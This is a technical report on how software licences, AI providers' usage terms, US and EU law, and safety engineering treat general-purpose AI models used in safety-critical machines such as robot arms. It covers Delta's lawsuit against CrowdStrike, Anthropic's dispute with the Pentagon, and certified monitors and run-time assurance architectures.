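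Thomas asks whether software has become safety-critical if so many organisations depend on it that its failure can endanger people. CrowdStrike's product ran on the same computers as programs that dispatched ambulances or detected fires, and it could stop those programs even though it did neither job itself. In functional-safety terms, it was not independent of them, and an exclusion clause in a licence does not make it independent. An assessor would have the same concern if the model driving the robot arm shared a computer with the stop logic.

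The largest known legal dispute over the outage concerns money rather than injuries. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and says it lost $550 million but saved $50 million on fuel. Stempel (2025) reports in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* that a Georgia judge allowed Delta in May 2025 to pursue a claim of gross negligence. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer.

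CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to single-digit millions of dollars, which would cover less than 2% of Delta's net loss. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike relied on two provisions in a 2022 contract, a limit on liability and an exclusion of indirect losses. Neither provision depends on whether Delta's use of the software was critical. Delta's general arguments for going beyond the contract's limits did not persuade the judge, who had not yet decided what CrowdStrike owed, if anything.

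A lawsuit by airline passengers did not test the exclusion either. A federal court in Texas dismissed the suit because a law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims about airline services, according to CrowdStrike (2025).

It is unclear whether any vendor has ever enforced a critical-use ban against a customer. Neither the Congressional Research Service nor the reports on Delta's lawsuit describe CrowdStrike accusing a hospital or call centre of breaking its licence. Vendors have little incentive to enforce these bans because they would lose a paying customer. They would also often learn of the use only after an accident, when drawing attention to it could prompt questions about why they had sold the product there.

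### What US law does with a disclaimer when someone is hurt

Wells and Baker were largely right that a disclaimer is weaker after an injury than after a financial loss. US states have adopted the Uniform Commercial Code for sales of goods, and courts often apply it to packaged software. The Code lets companies limit damages for commercial losses. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), for example, a construction company used a program with a bug and submitted a bid $1.95 million too low. The Supreme Court of Washington State enforced the licence, which limited damages to the price of the software.

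The same code treats a limit on damages for personal injuries from consumer goods as "prima facie unconscionable", which means a court will normally refuse to enforce it unless the seller can justify it. Courts had begun to take this view before most states adopted the code. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a woman was injured when the steering of a new car failed, and the contract her husband had signed limited the remedy to replacing defective parts. The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to apply the limit.

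A worker struck by a robot arm is not a consumer and has usually signed no contract with the software's vendor. The worker can sue under product liability law, which in many states does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless if the product had a manufacturing defect. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, states that disclaimers do not bar or reduce valid claims for harm to people from new products. A licence between the vendor and the robot builder therefore can't take away the worker's claim, though it may determine which company bears the cost.

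The vendor may be able to argue that software is not a product, a question US courts have not settled in general. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it contrasted the book with aviation charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be more like the charts. The court's decision did not depend on the remark about software, so the remark does not bind later courts.

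The most informative case on critical-use warnings involves jaw implants that a company called Vitek made in the 1980s with Teflon from the chemical manufacturer DuPont. DuPont had told Vitek that it made Teflon for industrial purposes and that Vitek would have to judge for itself whether the material was suitable for medical use. The implants broke down and injured many patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont.

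DuPont won almost every case. In 1996, a federal appeals court ruled in its favour because a company that supplies a safe material with many uses does not have to investigate every customer's finished product. DuPont's warning supported this defence but was not its main basis. Johnson's prediction was also right, since DuPont still spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself. In 1993, it decided to stop supplying material for permanent implants. Refusing to sell kept Teflon out of new implants, which the warning had not done. Other suppliers withdrew too, and in 1998 Congress passed a law protecting suppliers so that implant makers could still obtain materials.

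A software vendor could use the same argument if its product worked properly and the customer chose it for the wrong job, but not if the product was defective, as the CrowdStrike update was. If a general-purpose model overlooks a crouching worker, it may be hard to say whether the model was defective or used for the wrong job. The injured worker's lawyers would call the missed detection a defect, and the developer would reply that nobody had designed the model for a protective stop.

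Contracts have moved much of the liability from vendors to business customers, but mainly through caps on damages that apply to every use. If an injured person sues the vendor, a clause excluding critical use is at most useful evidence that the vendor gave a warning. That evidence is weaker if the vendor advertised to the customers it had warned, because the vendor can then hardly argue that their use was unforeseeable.

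### Certified versions of ordinary software

A vendor whose standard licence excludes critical use can sell a separate version for it, and many companies do sell such versions. QNX offers a general operating system along with QNX OS for Safety, which TÜV Rheinland has certified for use up to SIL 3. Red Hat likewise sells a certified version of Linux for cars. In 2006, an industry group began to define Safety-Critical Java, a form of the language that leaves out features that make programs hard to analyse. The group wanted developers to be able to write Java software that aviation authorities could certify.

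The exclusions are probably not the main reason these products exist. SAFERTOS, a small operating system certified for use up to SIL 3, started from the design of FreeRTOS, which is open source and has a licence that does not ban critical use. Customers still needed another version, because permission to use FreeRTOS did not give them the specification, tests and safety manual that an assessor expects. A company that removed every exclusion from its licence would still have to supply these materials.

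A ban could still push some customers towards the certified version, especially if the same vendor sells both and charges more for the certified one. Evidence of this would be a customer who could have used the ordinary version but switched because of its licence. Without such evidence, safety standards are a better explanation for why customers choose the certified version, because the standards apply even where the licence permits any use.

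## What do model providers' terms and current law say about safety-critical use?

AI providers' current terms range from a ban on all safety-critical work to no restriction at all. Google has one of the strictest bans, although it offers models for controlling robots. A robot builder has to deal with these terms separately from the safety standards, because neither a provider's permission to use a model nor an assessor's certificate counts toward the other.

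### Models that run on the provider's servers

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) apply to developers who build products on Gemini models. The "Hardware Safety" section prohibits using robotics models for "safety-critical applications or work", such as healthcare, transportation and any area where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. This clearly rules out using the model for the robot arm's protective stop, and it may also rule out letting the model drive the arm. The builder could argue that a separate stop system keeps people safe when the model malfunctions, but the arm could still cause property damage by dropping an expensive part.

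Google's general terms for its programming interfaces also apply, and they ban activities where a failure could cause death, injury or environmental damage, such as running nuclear facilities or air traffic control (Google, 2021). A separate ban prevents customers from using the Gemini service in clinical practice or in any way that needs clearance from a medical device regulator, so a company like Aidoc could not build its rib-fracture software on Gemini under these terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is milder, requiring human supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights in fields such as healthcare, but customers have to comply with all of these documents.

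OpenAI restricts safety-critical use but does not ban it outright. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include critical infrastructure, medicine and "product safety components". Vehicles and heavy machinery are not on the list, but the list only gives examples, and the rule covers any action that materially affects someone's safety. The earlier *Usage Policies* (2025) covered high-stakes "decisions", which left more room to argue that a robot's movements fell outside the rule.

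Human review can work for a medical report but is too slow for a protective stop. Machinery engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so a person could walk eight metres while a reviewer spent five seconds on one camera image. OpenAI's human review requirement therefore seems to exclude its models from the stop function, unless the company counts a review of the design as human review or grants one of its case-by-case exceptions.

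Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules for machines. They apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and could, for example, steer a vehicle, crush someone, administer a drug or trigger an emergency shutoff. Anthropic allows all of these on three conditions:

- A qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time.
- The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when the connection to Anthropic is lost.
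- The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model's output, must enforce any safety limits on matters such as speed, force and operating area.

A builder whose model drives the arm could meet these conditions with ordinary safety equipment. It is less clear whether the builder could meet them if the model itself stops the arm. Anthropic allows models to trigger emergency shutoffs under these conditions, but it seems that something other than the model has to keep the arm away from people. Anthropic also says its conditions do not replace certification under machinery, vehicle, aviation or medical device law.

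This policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to output that reached consumers, so they did not cover a company selling robots to factories. The new requirements apply to anyone who controls dangerous equipment with Anthropic's models. They do not apply to code that a qualified person reviews before a machine runs it, so a model could still help write the stop function.

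### Models that anyone can download

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans uses that present a risk of death or bodily harm, including the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Meta had the same ban for its earlier Llama 3 models. An industrial robot arm may or may not count as heavy machinery, but a builder who used Llama to prevent injuries from one would be relying on a narrow reading of that term.

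Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity supplier that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's grid. The ban applies even if the supplier holds a government certification as an operator of critical infrastructure. By the same logic, a builder who obtained SIL 2 for a stop function based on Llama could still be in breach of the licence. Meta considers requests for exceptions case by case. It also does not license the image-reading versions of Llama to companies based in the EU, although they may use finished products that contain one.

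Meta released a newer model, Muse Glimmer, under different terms in August 2026. It has 30 billion parameters, accepts images and runs on a single graphics card. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, gives the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence, and lists only illegal uses and breaches of that licence as out of scope. Meta recommends extra safeguards, such as human confirmation of irreversible actions. The card also mentions a usage policy, but the link to it is an unfilled placeholder.

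The Chinese company Alibaba releases Qwen3-235B, the model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman, under the same licence, Apache 2.0. The licence does not restrict what people do with the software, but it disclaims all warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose, and makes users responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate. Anyone who passes the software on may sell a warranty for it at their own risk, so a specialist firm could offer a supported version of Qwen3-235B for one factory task, much as Red Hat sells a supported version of Linux.

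| Terms | Critical infrastructure | Vehicles and heavy machinery | Medical use | Product safety components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed with human review | Not named, but human review if safety is affected | Allowed with human review | Allowed with human review |
| Anthropic | Bans disruption; operation allowed with human control | Allowed with human control and independent limits | Allowed with professional review or human control | Not named, but emergency shutoffs allowed with human control |
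| Google, Gemini API | Banned if a failure could injure people | Banned if a failure could injure people | Banned | Banned if a failure could injure people |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Banned | Banned | Bans unlicensed practice | Not named, but uses that risk injury are banned |
| Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer, Qwen3-235B) | Disclaimer only | Disclaimer only | Disclaimer only | Disclaimer only |

### What a provider can enforce

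A provider that hosts its model can monitor customers and cut them off. Anthropic may warn a customer or slow, suspend or terminate its access, and Google may suspend access without notice. Under Meta's terms for its own hosted models, which ConductAtlas reproduces, Meta may change or remove a model at any time without notice. Providers can use these powers to stop safety-critical use only if they notice it. If a customer sends a picture of a workbench and asks for "stop" or "continue", the provider can't tell from the request whether the answer goes to a robot or to a training exercise.

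Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. Practice may have changed since then. If a provider suspended the robot builder's account during a shift, the arm would lose its model, so enforcement is a hazard as well as a legal risk.

Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer loses these powers. Meta says it cannot see what people enter into a downloaded Llama model or what comes out. Meta could still sue a company that broke Llama's licence by running a power grid with it, but would first have to hear about it from someone else, perhaps after an accident. Alibaba could not sue over the same use of Qwen3-235B, because that model's licence does not ban it and is irrevocable.

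### When EU law treats a model as a safety component

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main product requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. It defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The second criterion is broader than IEC 61508's scope. A model that stops a machine for safety meets both criteria. A model that only drives the machine can also be a safety component, unless other protection makes its failure harmless.

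Under the EU AI Act, a safety component is high-risk if the finished product is covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act and must be assessed by a third party, as lifts and many medical devices must. Safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or water, gas, heating or electricity supplies are also high-risk, even if no product law requires an assessment.

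The high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for products, but the 2026 amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament settled these dates in May 2026 and also agreed to take machinery out of the Act's direct application. The European Commission is to add requirements for AI in machines through the Machinery Regulation instead, so the AI Act matters more to makers of lifts than to makers of robot arms.

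### The documents that Article 25 lets a provider withhold

Suppose a lift company uses a general-purpose AI system to check whether anyone is standing in the doorway. This use makes the system high-risk, and nobody sold it for that purpose, so the lift company becomes its legal provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. The company has to manage the risks, document the design and data, keep logs and demonstrate accuracy.

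The original provider must supply information, reasonable technical access and help with the assessment, unless it has "clearly specified" that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. A clause against critical use therefore releases the provider from handing over documents, a legal effect that the older software clauses lacked.

Google's terms probably meet this test for safety components, though Google doesn't refer to the AI Act's categories in them. It is less clear whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms do, because they allow high-stakes uses under conditions rather than clearly refusing them. An Apache licence on its own contains no refusal. Courts have not ruled on any of this because the high-risk requirements have not yet taken effect.

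The exception gives providers a reason to forbid safety-critical use, even if they do little to enforce the ban. A provider that permits such use may have to do a lot of paperwork for it, while one that forbids it owes its customers less help. The argument for the exception is that a chatbot developer did not choose to have its model used in lifts. Without a way to refuse, it might have to support thousands of products it knows nothing about, or stop selling in the EU.

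Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models a description of the model, including its architecture, size, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. This duty still applies when a developer's terms prohibit high-risk use. Developers of free, open source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the Act.

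The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Free, open source components are exempt from this requirement, unless they are general-purpose models. But it is hard to see how Google could sign such an agreement for a use that its own terms forbid, and a company that downloads a model may never deal with the model's developer.

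The lift company would then give its assessor a general description of the model and its own test results, which is much less than route 3S requires. The company cannot reconstruct how the developer selected the training images, which weaknesses appeared during training, or what changed between two versions.

### Third-party assessment under the Machinery Regulation

The robot arm falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers of most machines may assess conformity themselves, but for a short list of products they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", and machines with built-in systems of this kind. For these machines, the compulsory assessment covers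 only the built-in system.

It is debatable whether a frozen model, whose weights no longer change, is "self-evolving". The phrase could cover only systems that continue to learn in the factory, or it could cover any behaviour that developed through training instead of programming. The first reading fits the words better, but the second fits the purpose of the rule better, because a notified body has as much reason to examine a frozen detector as one that is still learning.

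The dispute makes little difference for a separate sensor like NeuraSafe. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and manufacturers of products on that list may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards (standards the EU recognises as satisfying the law) for all the relevant requirements. Without a harmonised standard that covers learned detection, the manufacturer needs a notified body under either reading. The dispute matters more for a robot builder who puts a frozen model into the arm's own stop system, because under the narrow reading the builder would not need a notified body.

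A model that drives the arm but has no safety function does not trigger the compulsory assessment. The regulation still affects it, because control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

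A notified body decides whether a product meets the legal requirements and does not award a SIL. It will still want much of the evidence that a SIL assessment would need, but the regulation does not oblige a model's developer to supply any.

### Who pays when the arm hits someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or a remote server. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

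If a robot arm injures a worker because its model failed to detect them, the worker can claim against the robot's manufacturer. The worker can also claim against the model's developer if the manufacturer built the model into the robot as a component and the model was defective. Neither company can use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes the worker. For example, Google caps its liability at six months of fees, but that cap would not bind the worker.

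The cap can still determine which company ultimately pays. Google's terms require business customers to cover Google's costs when a third party sues over misuse or a breach of the terms. If the builder had used Gemini for the stop function despite the ban, Google might have to compensate the worker and could then try to recover the money from the builder. The older licence clauses worked similarly.

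An exclusion clause might also help the developer's defence. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the larger product, so a developer could argue that the fault lay in using a general-purpose model for a safety-critical task. However, according to the directive's preamble, a notice cannot make a defective product safe. The defence would be easier for the developer of a writing assistant than for a company that offers models for controlling robots.

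Courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer that withheld its records from the builder under Article 25 might therefore have to produce them in court after an accident.

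The directive does not apply to free and open source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it is unclear whether this exemption covers models that Meta or Alibaba give away. If it does, the robot's manufacturer bears the liability alone. The directive also does not cover lost production or damage to property used only for professional purposes, so contractual limits on those losses can remain valid.

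### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested whether a provider can keep restrictions that a powerful customer opposes. Anthropic had held a contract with the department worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and the military used its model Claude on classified networks. Anthropic insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for every lawful use and set a deadline of 27 February.

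After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* also dates the designation to 27 February and links it to the two limits.

The department argued that Congress and military commanders should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a private supplier should have no veto. It said it did not intend to break surveillance law, so it saw no need for a separate promise to a vendor. It also feared that a company with objections might withdraw or alter its model during an operation. That worry is reasonable for anyone who relies on a hosted model, including a factory.

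As part of its case on weapons, Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers as well as civilians. On surveillance, it argued that the law did not yet account for what AI can infer from data that agencies can buy. It also said that the department was free to choose another supplier, but not to punish a company for its position.

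The courts split at first. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic was therefore still excluded from defence contracts when the appeals court heard arguments in May.

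Anthropic's policy, in force since November, still bans weapons development, battlefield management and tracking people without their consent. Anthropic may tailor restrictions for some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its approval for national security work and bans mass domestic surveillance.

Anthropic kept its restrictions by refusing to change the contract and accepting the loss of a major customer, but it could not stop the department from buying another company's model. A robot builder who finds Google's terms too strict can avoid them even more easily, because Muse Glimmer and Qwen3-235B are free to download and their licence does not ban safety-critical use.

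## Can a separate safety system carry the integrity instead of the model?

A robot builder who downloads a model under a permissive licence still has no evidence to support an integrity level for it. The model may not need one if it only controls how the robot's arm moves, because the builder can leave the model uncertified and rely on a certified safety monitor to keep people safe. A safety monitor is a separate, simpler system that watches another system and forces it into a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.

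### From a proposed movement to a stop

On the robot arm, the design works as follows:

1. The model receives camera images and an instruction, and proposes a movement.
2. An ordinary motor controller carries out the movement.
3. Certified sensors measure the arm's actual speed, force and position, and a certified laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person.
4. A certified safety controller compares these measurements with fixed limits many times a second.
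5. If a measurement crosses its limit, the safety controller cuts the power to the motors and the brake stops the arm. The model has no means of preventing or delaying this.

The safety controller only compares numbers and does not have to determine whether a movement makes sense, so its program can be short enough for engineers to specify completely and for an assessor to read.

The limits depend on each other. Let v be the arm's speed, t the time the scanner and safety controller need to react, and b the time the brake needs. A person walks towards the arm at the usual 1.6 metres per second. The stop then has to begin while the person is still at least this far away:

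S = 1.6 × (t + b) + v × t + ½ × v × b

For an arm moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.3 seconds, the required separation distance S is 0.89 metres, plus a margin for outstretched hands and measurement errors. If the model drives the arm at twice that speed, the same brake needs 0.6 seconds and S rises to 1.92 metres. The builder must therefore design for the highest speed the arm can reach or have the safety controller enforce a lower one. Telling the model to move slowly is not enough, because people's safety would then depend on the model obeying.

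### Simplex and run-time assurance

Engineers used this approach long before they had general-purpose models. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for control software that was too complex to verify. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, well-verified controller stands by. A decision unit switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

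Engineers calculate the recoverable states in advance. For many machines, one inequality, xᵀPx ≤ 1, can describe these states. The vector x lists the machine's current state, such as its position and speed. Engineers choose the matrix P so that xᵀPx keeps shrinking once the simple controller has taken over. For the robot arm, the simple controller is just a brake. A robot that balances on two wheels would fall over if it lost power, so its simple controller must be able to keep it balanced and must take over while the robot is leaning only slightly.

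ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, applies the same idea to unmanned aircraft under the name run-time assurance. ASTM, a standards organisation, calls the untrusted part the "complex function". This can be a machine learning program, a component from the car industry or anything else that lacks the evidence DO-178C requires. Four trusted parts surround it:

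- an input manager, which checks that incoming data are valid and consistent with each other
- a safety monitor, which looks for signs that the aircraft is about to leave its safe state
- a recovery function, which can keep the aircraft safe without the complex function
- a switch, which connects either the complex function or the recovery function to the aircraft

The designer has to develop these four parts to the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. ASTM recommends determining that level by starting with the hazard that a failure of the complex function would cause. The complex function itself doesn't need an assurance level, but ASTM warns designers not to use the method as a substitute for designing the function well.

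The monitor uses two boundaries. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the protection has failed, so the monitor acts at the inner one, which must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch to the recovery function and complete the recovery. If the inner boundary is set too cautiously, the recovery function will keep interrupting normal flight.

This protection only works in situations where the monitor can detect the danger and the recovery function can deal with it. ASTM expresses this as the overlap of two sets,

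D(protected) = D(monitor) ∩ D(recovery),

and requires the designer to keep the aircraft inside the overlap. The robot arm's brake works in every position, but a scanner mounted in front of the bench may not cover the floor behind it. The builder then has to add another scanner, fence off the back or prevent the arm from reaching there.

ASTM's main example is the system that prevents some US Air Force F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The untrusted "complex function" is the pilot, who has a licence but may become disoriented or lose consciousness. The system leaves the pilot in control until a collision is imminent, then has an autopilot pull the aircraft away and hands back control once the path is clear. It needs data on where the aircraft is heading and where the ground is, but not on why the pilot is failing to react.

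ASTM says one advantage is that developers can change the complex function after certification without needing as much new approval. This would suit developers who want to replace a general-purpose model every few months.

### When the model may carry no integrity level

The car safety standard ISO 26262 has a formal procedure, called decomposition, for dividing a safety requirement between two redundant channels. No Magic, a maker of engineering software, lists three ways to split a requirement at ASIL D, the strictest level. A requirement rated QM (quality management) has no ASIL and needs only ordinary quality procedures.

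| Split of an ASIL D requirement | If a model is the weaker channel |
|---|---|
| D + QM | The model needs no ASIL, and the other channel carries all of ASIL D |
| C + A | The model needs ASIL A |
| B + B | The model needs ASIL B |

A general-purpose model can use only the first split, because its developer cannot supply the evidence for even ASIL A. The other channel must then meet the full requirement on its own. Likewise, under IEC 61508, the robot arm's scanner, safety controller and brake must together reach SIL 2 without relying on the model.

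Decomposition is only valid if the two channels are sufficiently independent. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), each channel must be able to achieve the safety goal on its own, and if they are not independent enough, both inherit the original ASIL. A model that shares a weakness with its monitor would therefore need ASIL D itself.

ISO covers the analysis of such dependent failures in part 9 of the standard. Engineers look for faults that spread from one channel to the other and for single causes that disable both. For the robot arm, this leads to several requirements:

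- The model's software must not be able to stop, slow down or overwrite the monitor. Separate computers are the easiest way to ensure this. On a shared computer, the hardware has to reserve memory and processing time for the monitor.
- The monitor needs its own sensors. If the model and the monitor use the same camera, a dirty lens affects both.
- The monitor has to measure speed and distance itself, since a model that has overlooked a person will also report that nobody is near.
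- The model must have no access to the monitor's settings, including through the factory network.
- A loss of power must stop the arm, since a power cut can disable both channels at once.

Engineers can check most of these points with established methods, but a specification mistake shared by the model and the monitor is harder to find. If the builder assumes that nobody can approach from behind the bench, neither the model's tests nor the monitor's limits will cover someone who does.

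### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels is usually wrong, even if they share no parts, because some situations are difficult for both. Suppose one approach in 100 involves someone crouching, and each channel misses a tenth of these people but nobody else. Each channel then fails on one approach in 1,000, so multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in 1,000,000. Even if their misses among crouching people are independent, both actually fail together on one approach in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often.

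Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is justified. The case arose from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it may have no design faults.

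Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. Both channels can fail together only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
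3. Whether the simple channel has a fault is settled before the demand arrives, so a failure of the complex channel on that demand does not change q.

The probability that both fail is therefore at most

p × q.

Suppose a model recognises people and tries to stop the arm, but fails on one approach in 100, so p is 10⁻². If engineers put the probability of any dangerous fault in an independent stop channel at q = 10⁻³, the probability that both fail is at most 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby use the same two figures the other way round, with 10⁻³ for the complex channel and 10⁻² for the simple one. They add 10⁻⁵ for causes that could disable both channels, which gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

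The figure of one failure in 100,000 approaches averages over two possibilities and is not the failure rate of every robot. There is a 99.9% chance that the stop channel never fails in this way, and a 0.1% chance that it has a fault, in which case up to one approach in 100 could end in an accident. If the builder sells a thousand robots with the same stop channel, all of them have the fault or none do.

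The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The simple channel must be simple enough for perfection to be believable. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly verified software. A second neural network would not qualify.
- Either channel must be able to bring the system to a safe state.
- The tests behind p must reflect real use, as for any statistical claim.
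- Engineers must account for shared causes separately. In British civil nuclear systems, assessors have a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for such causes. With that limit, even two excellent channels with p and q of 10⁻⁴ could not support a claim below 10⁻⁵, although their product is 10⁻⁸.
- The calculation leaves out worn or broken hardware, which engineers have to add.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, one so close to perfect that the difference hardly matters in practice.

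"Perfect" also refers only to how the channel responds to the property it monitors. A controller may correctly stop the arm whenever the scanner measures a distance below 0.89 metres, and still fail to protect someone whose legs are hidden from the scanner by a trolley. Littlewood and Rushby treat how well a measurement matches the real danger as a separate question of reliability, because the match varies between situations.

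### The model decides how often the monitor has to act

Even if the monitor carries the whole integrity level, the model can make the robot less safe by triggering the monitor too often. The earlier target for the robot arm was one dangerous failure in 200 years. Suppose a conventional program keeps the arm well away from people, so the monitor has to act only once a day, and the monitor misses one demand in 100,000. The monitor then misses a demand once every 274 years on average, which meets the target.

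If a general-purpose model replaces the program and takes less predictable paths, the monitor may have to act 20 times a day. At that rate, the same monitor would miss a demand every 14 years. To meet the target of no more than one miss in 200 years, it could miss only one in 1.46 million demands, the number that would arise in that time. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 4.4 million tests without a miss instead of about 220,000.

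The increase affects only failures that depend on the situation, such as overlooking someone in an unusual position. A brake that wears out at a steady rate does not wear out 20 times faster because the model is error-prone, although frequent stops add some wear.

Littlewood and Rushby give a formula for this arrangement, in which a complex channel does all the work and a monitor only intervenes:

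rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × q

F is the rate at which the complex channel breaks a safety limit, q is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from parts the channel and monitor share. With q = 10⁻³ and no shared parts, the robot arm meets its target of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour only if the model breaks a limit no more than once in about 1,750 hours, or 73 days. If the model breaks a limit twenty times a day, the rate is far too high for this bound to help, and the builder would have to rely on direct tests of the monitor.

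IEC 61508 limits how reliable the builder can assume the model is. If the control system is not itself safety-related, the builder may not assume a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good the system's record is. Even that rate requires evidence, which under the zero-failure rule means 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

This weakens the advantage that ASTM sees in easy updates. A new version of the model may complete more tasks per hour but move closer to people, and its test scores would not show the extra demands on the monitor. The builder should therefore count the monitor's interventions before and after each update, even if the update does not affect the monitor's certificate. Under TR 5469, a model is at usage level C rather than D if it can affect the demand rate in a way that matters for safety.

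Unnecessary stops can also undermine safety. A monitor that halts production 20 times a day without good reason gives workers a motive to bypass it. In aircraft, a false alarm can itself be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight in May 1997 on which a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

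### NVIDIA Halos for Robotics

Commercial versions of this architecture are appearing. In June 2026, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines the IGX Thor AI computer with safety hardware and software. The computer's chip contains a "safety island", a separate processor with its own power, clocks and connections. A builder can run a general-purpose model on the main processor and the monitor on the island. This addresses several of the independence requirements, although the model and monitor still share a chip and may use the same sensors.

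NVIDIA describes the safety island as "SIL 3 capable", which is not a SIL for any robot. In its product brief, NVIDIA (2026) calls the process used to develop the chip compliant with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D, but only "compatible" with IEC 61508 up to SIL 3. The industry publication Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) adds details about the outside assessments. At the launch, the status was as follows:

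| Part | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Halos Core, the operating system | Certified by TÜV SÜD to ISO 26262, the car standard |
| The Thor chip | Inspected by TÜV SÜD |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor connection as a robotics platform | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting their readiness for certification |
| Automated loading of trailers by forklift | TÜV Rheinland had inspected the safety concept |
| Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility | NVIDIA's inspection lab was examining it, before certification by an outside body |

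None of these assessments gives a SIL to a general-purpose model. NVIDIA's lab, an accredited inspection body, checks whether customers have integrated Halos correctly and issues an inspection certificate. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) describes the lab's role as helping companies prepare for outside certification. The customer still needs a certificate from an organisation such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions. This outside certification matters because NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the success of products built on its platform.

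The forklift example departs from the design described so far. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own safety sensors detect the walls and cargo as obstacles and keep stopping it. NVIDIA's system uses cameras in the building and an AI program to check whether anyone is in the loading area. If the area seems empty and the forklift is inside the trailer, the system mutes the forklift's own protection and switches it back on when a worker enters.

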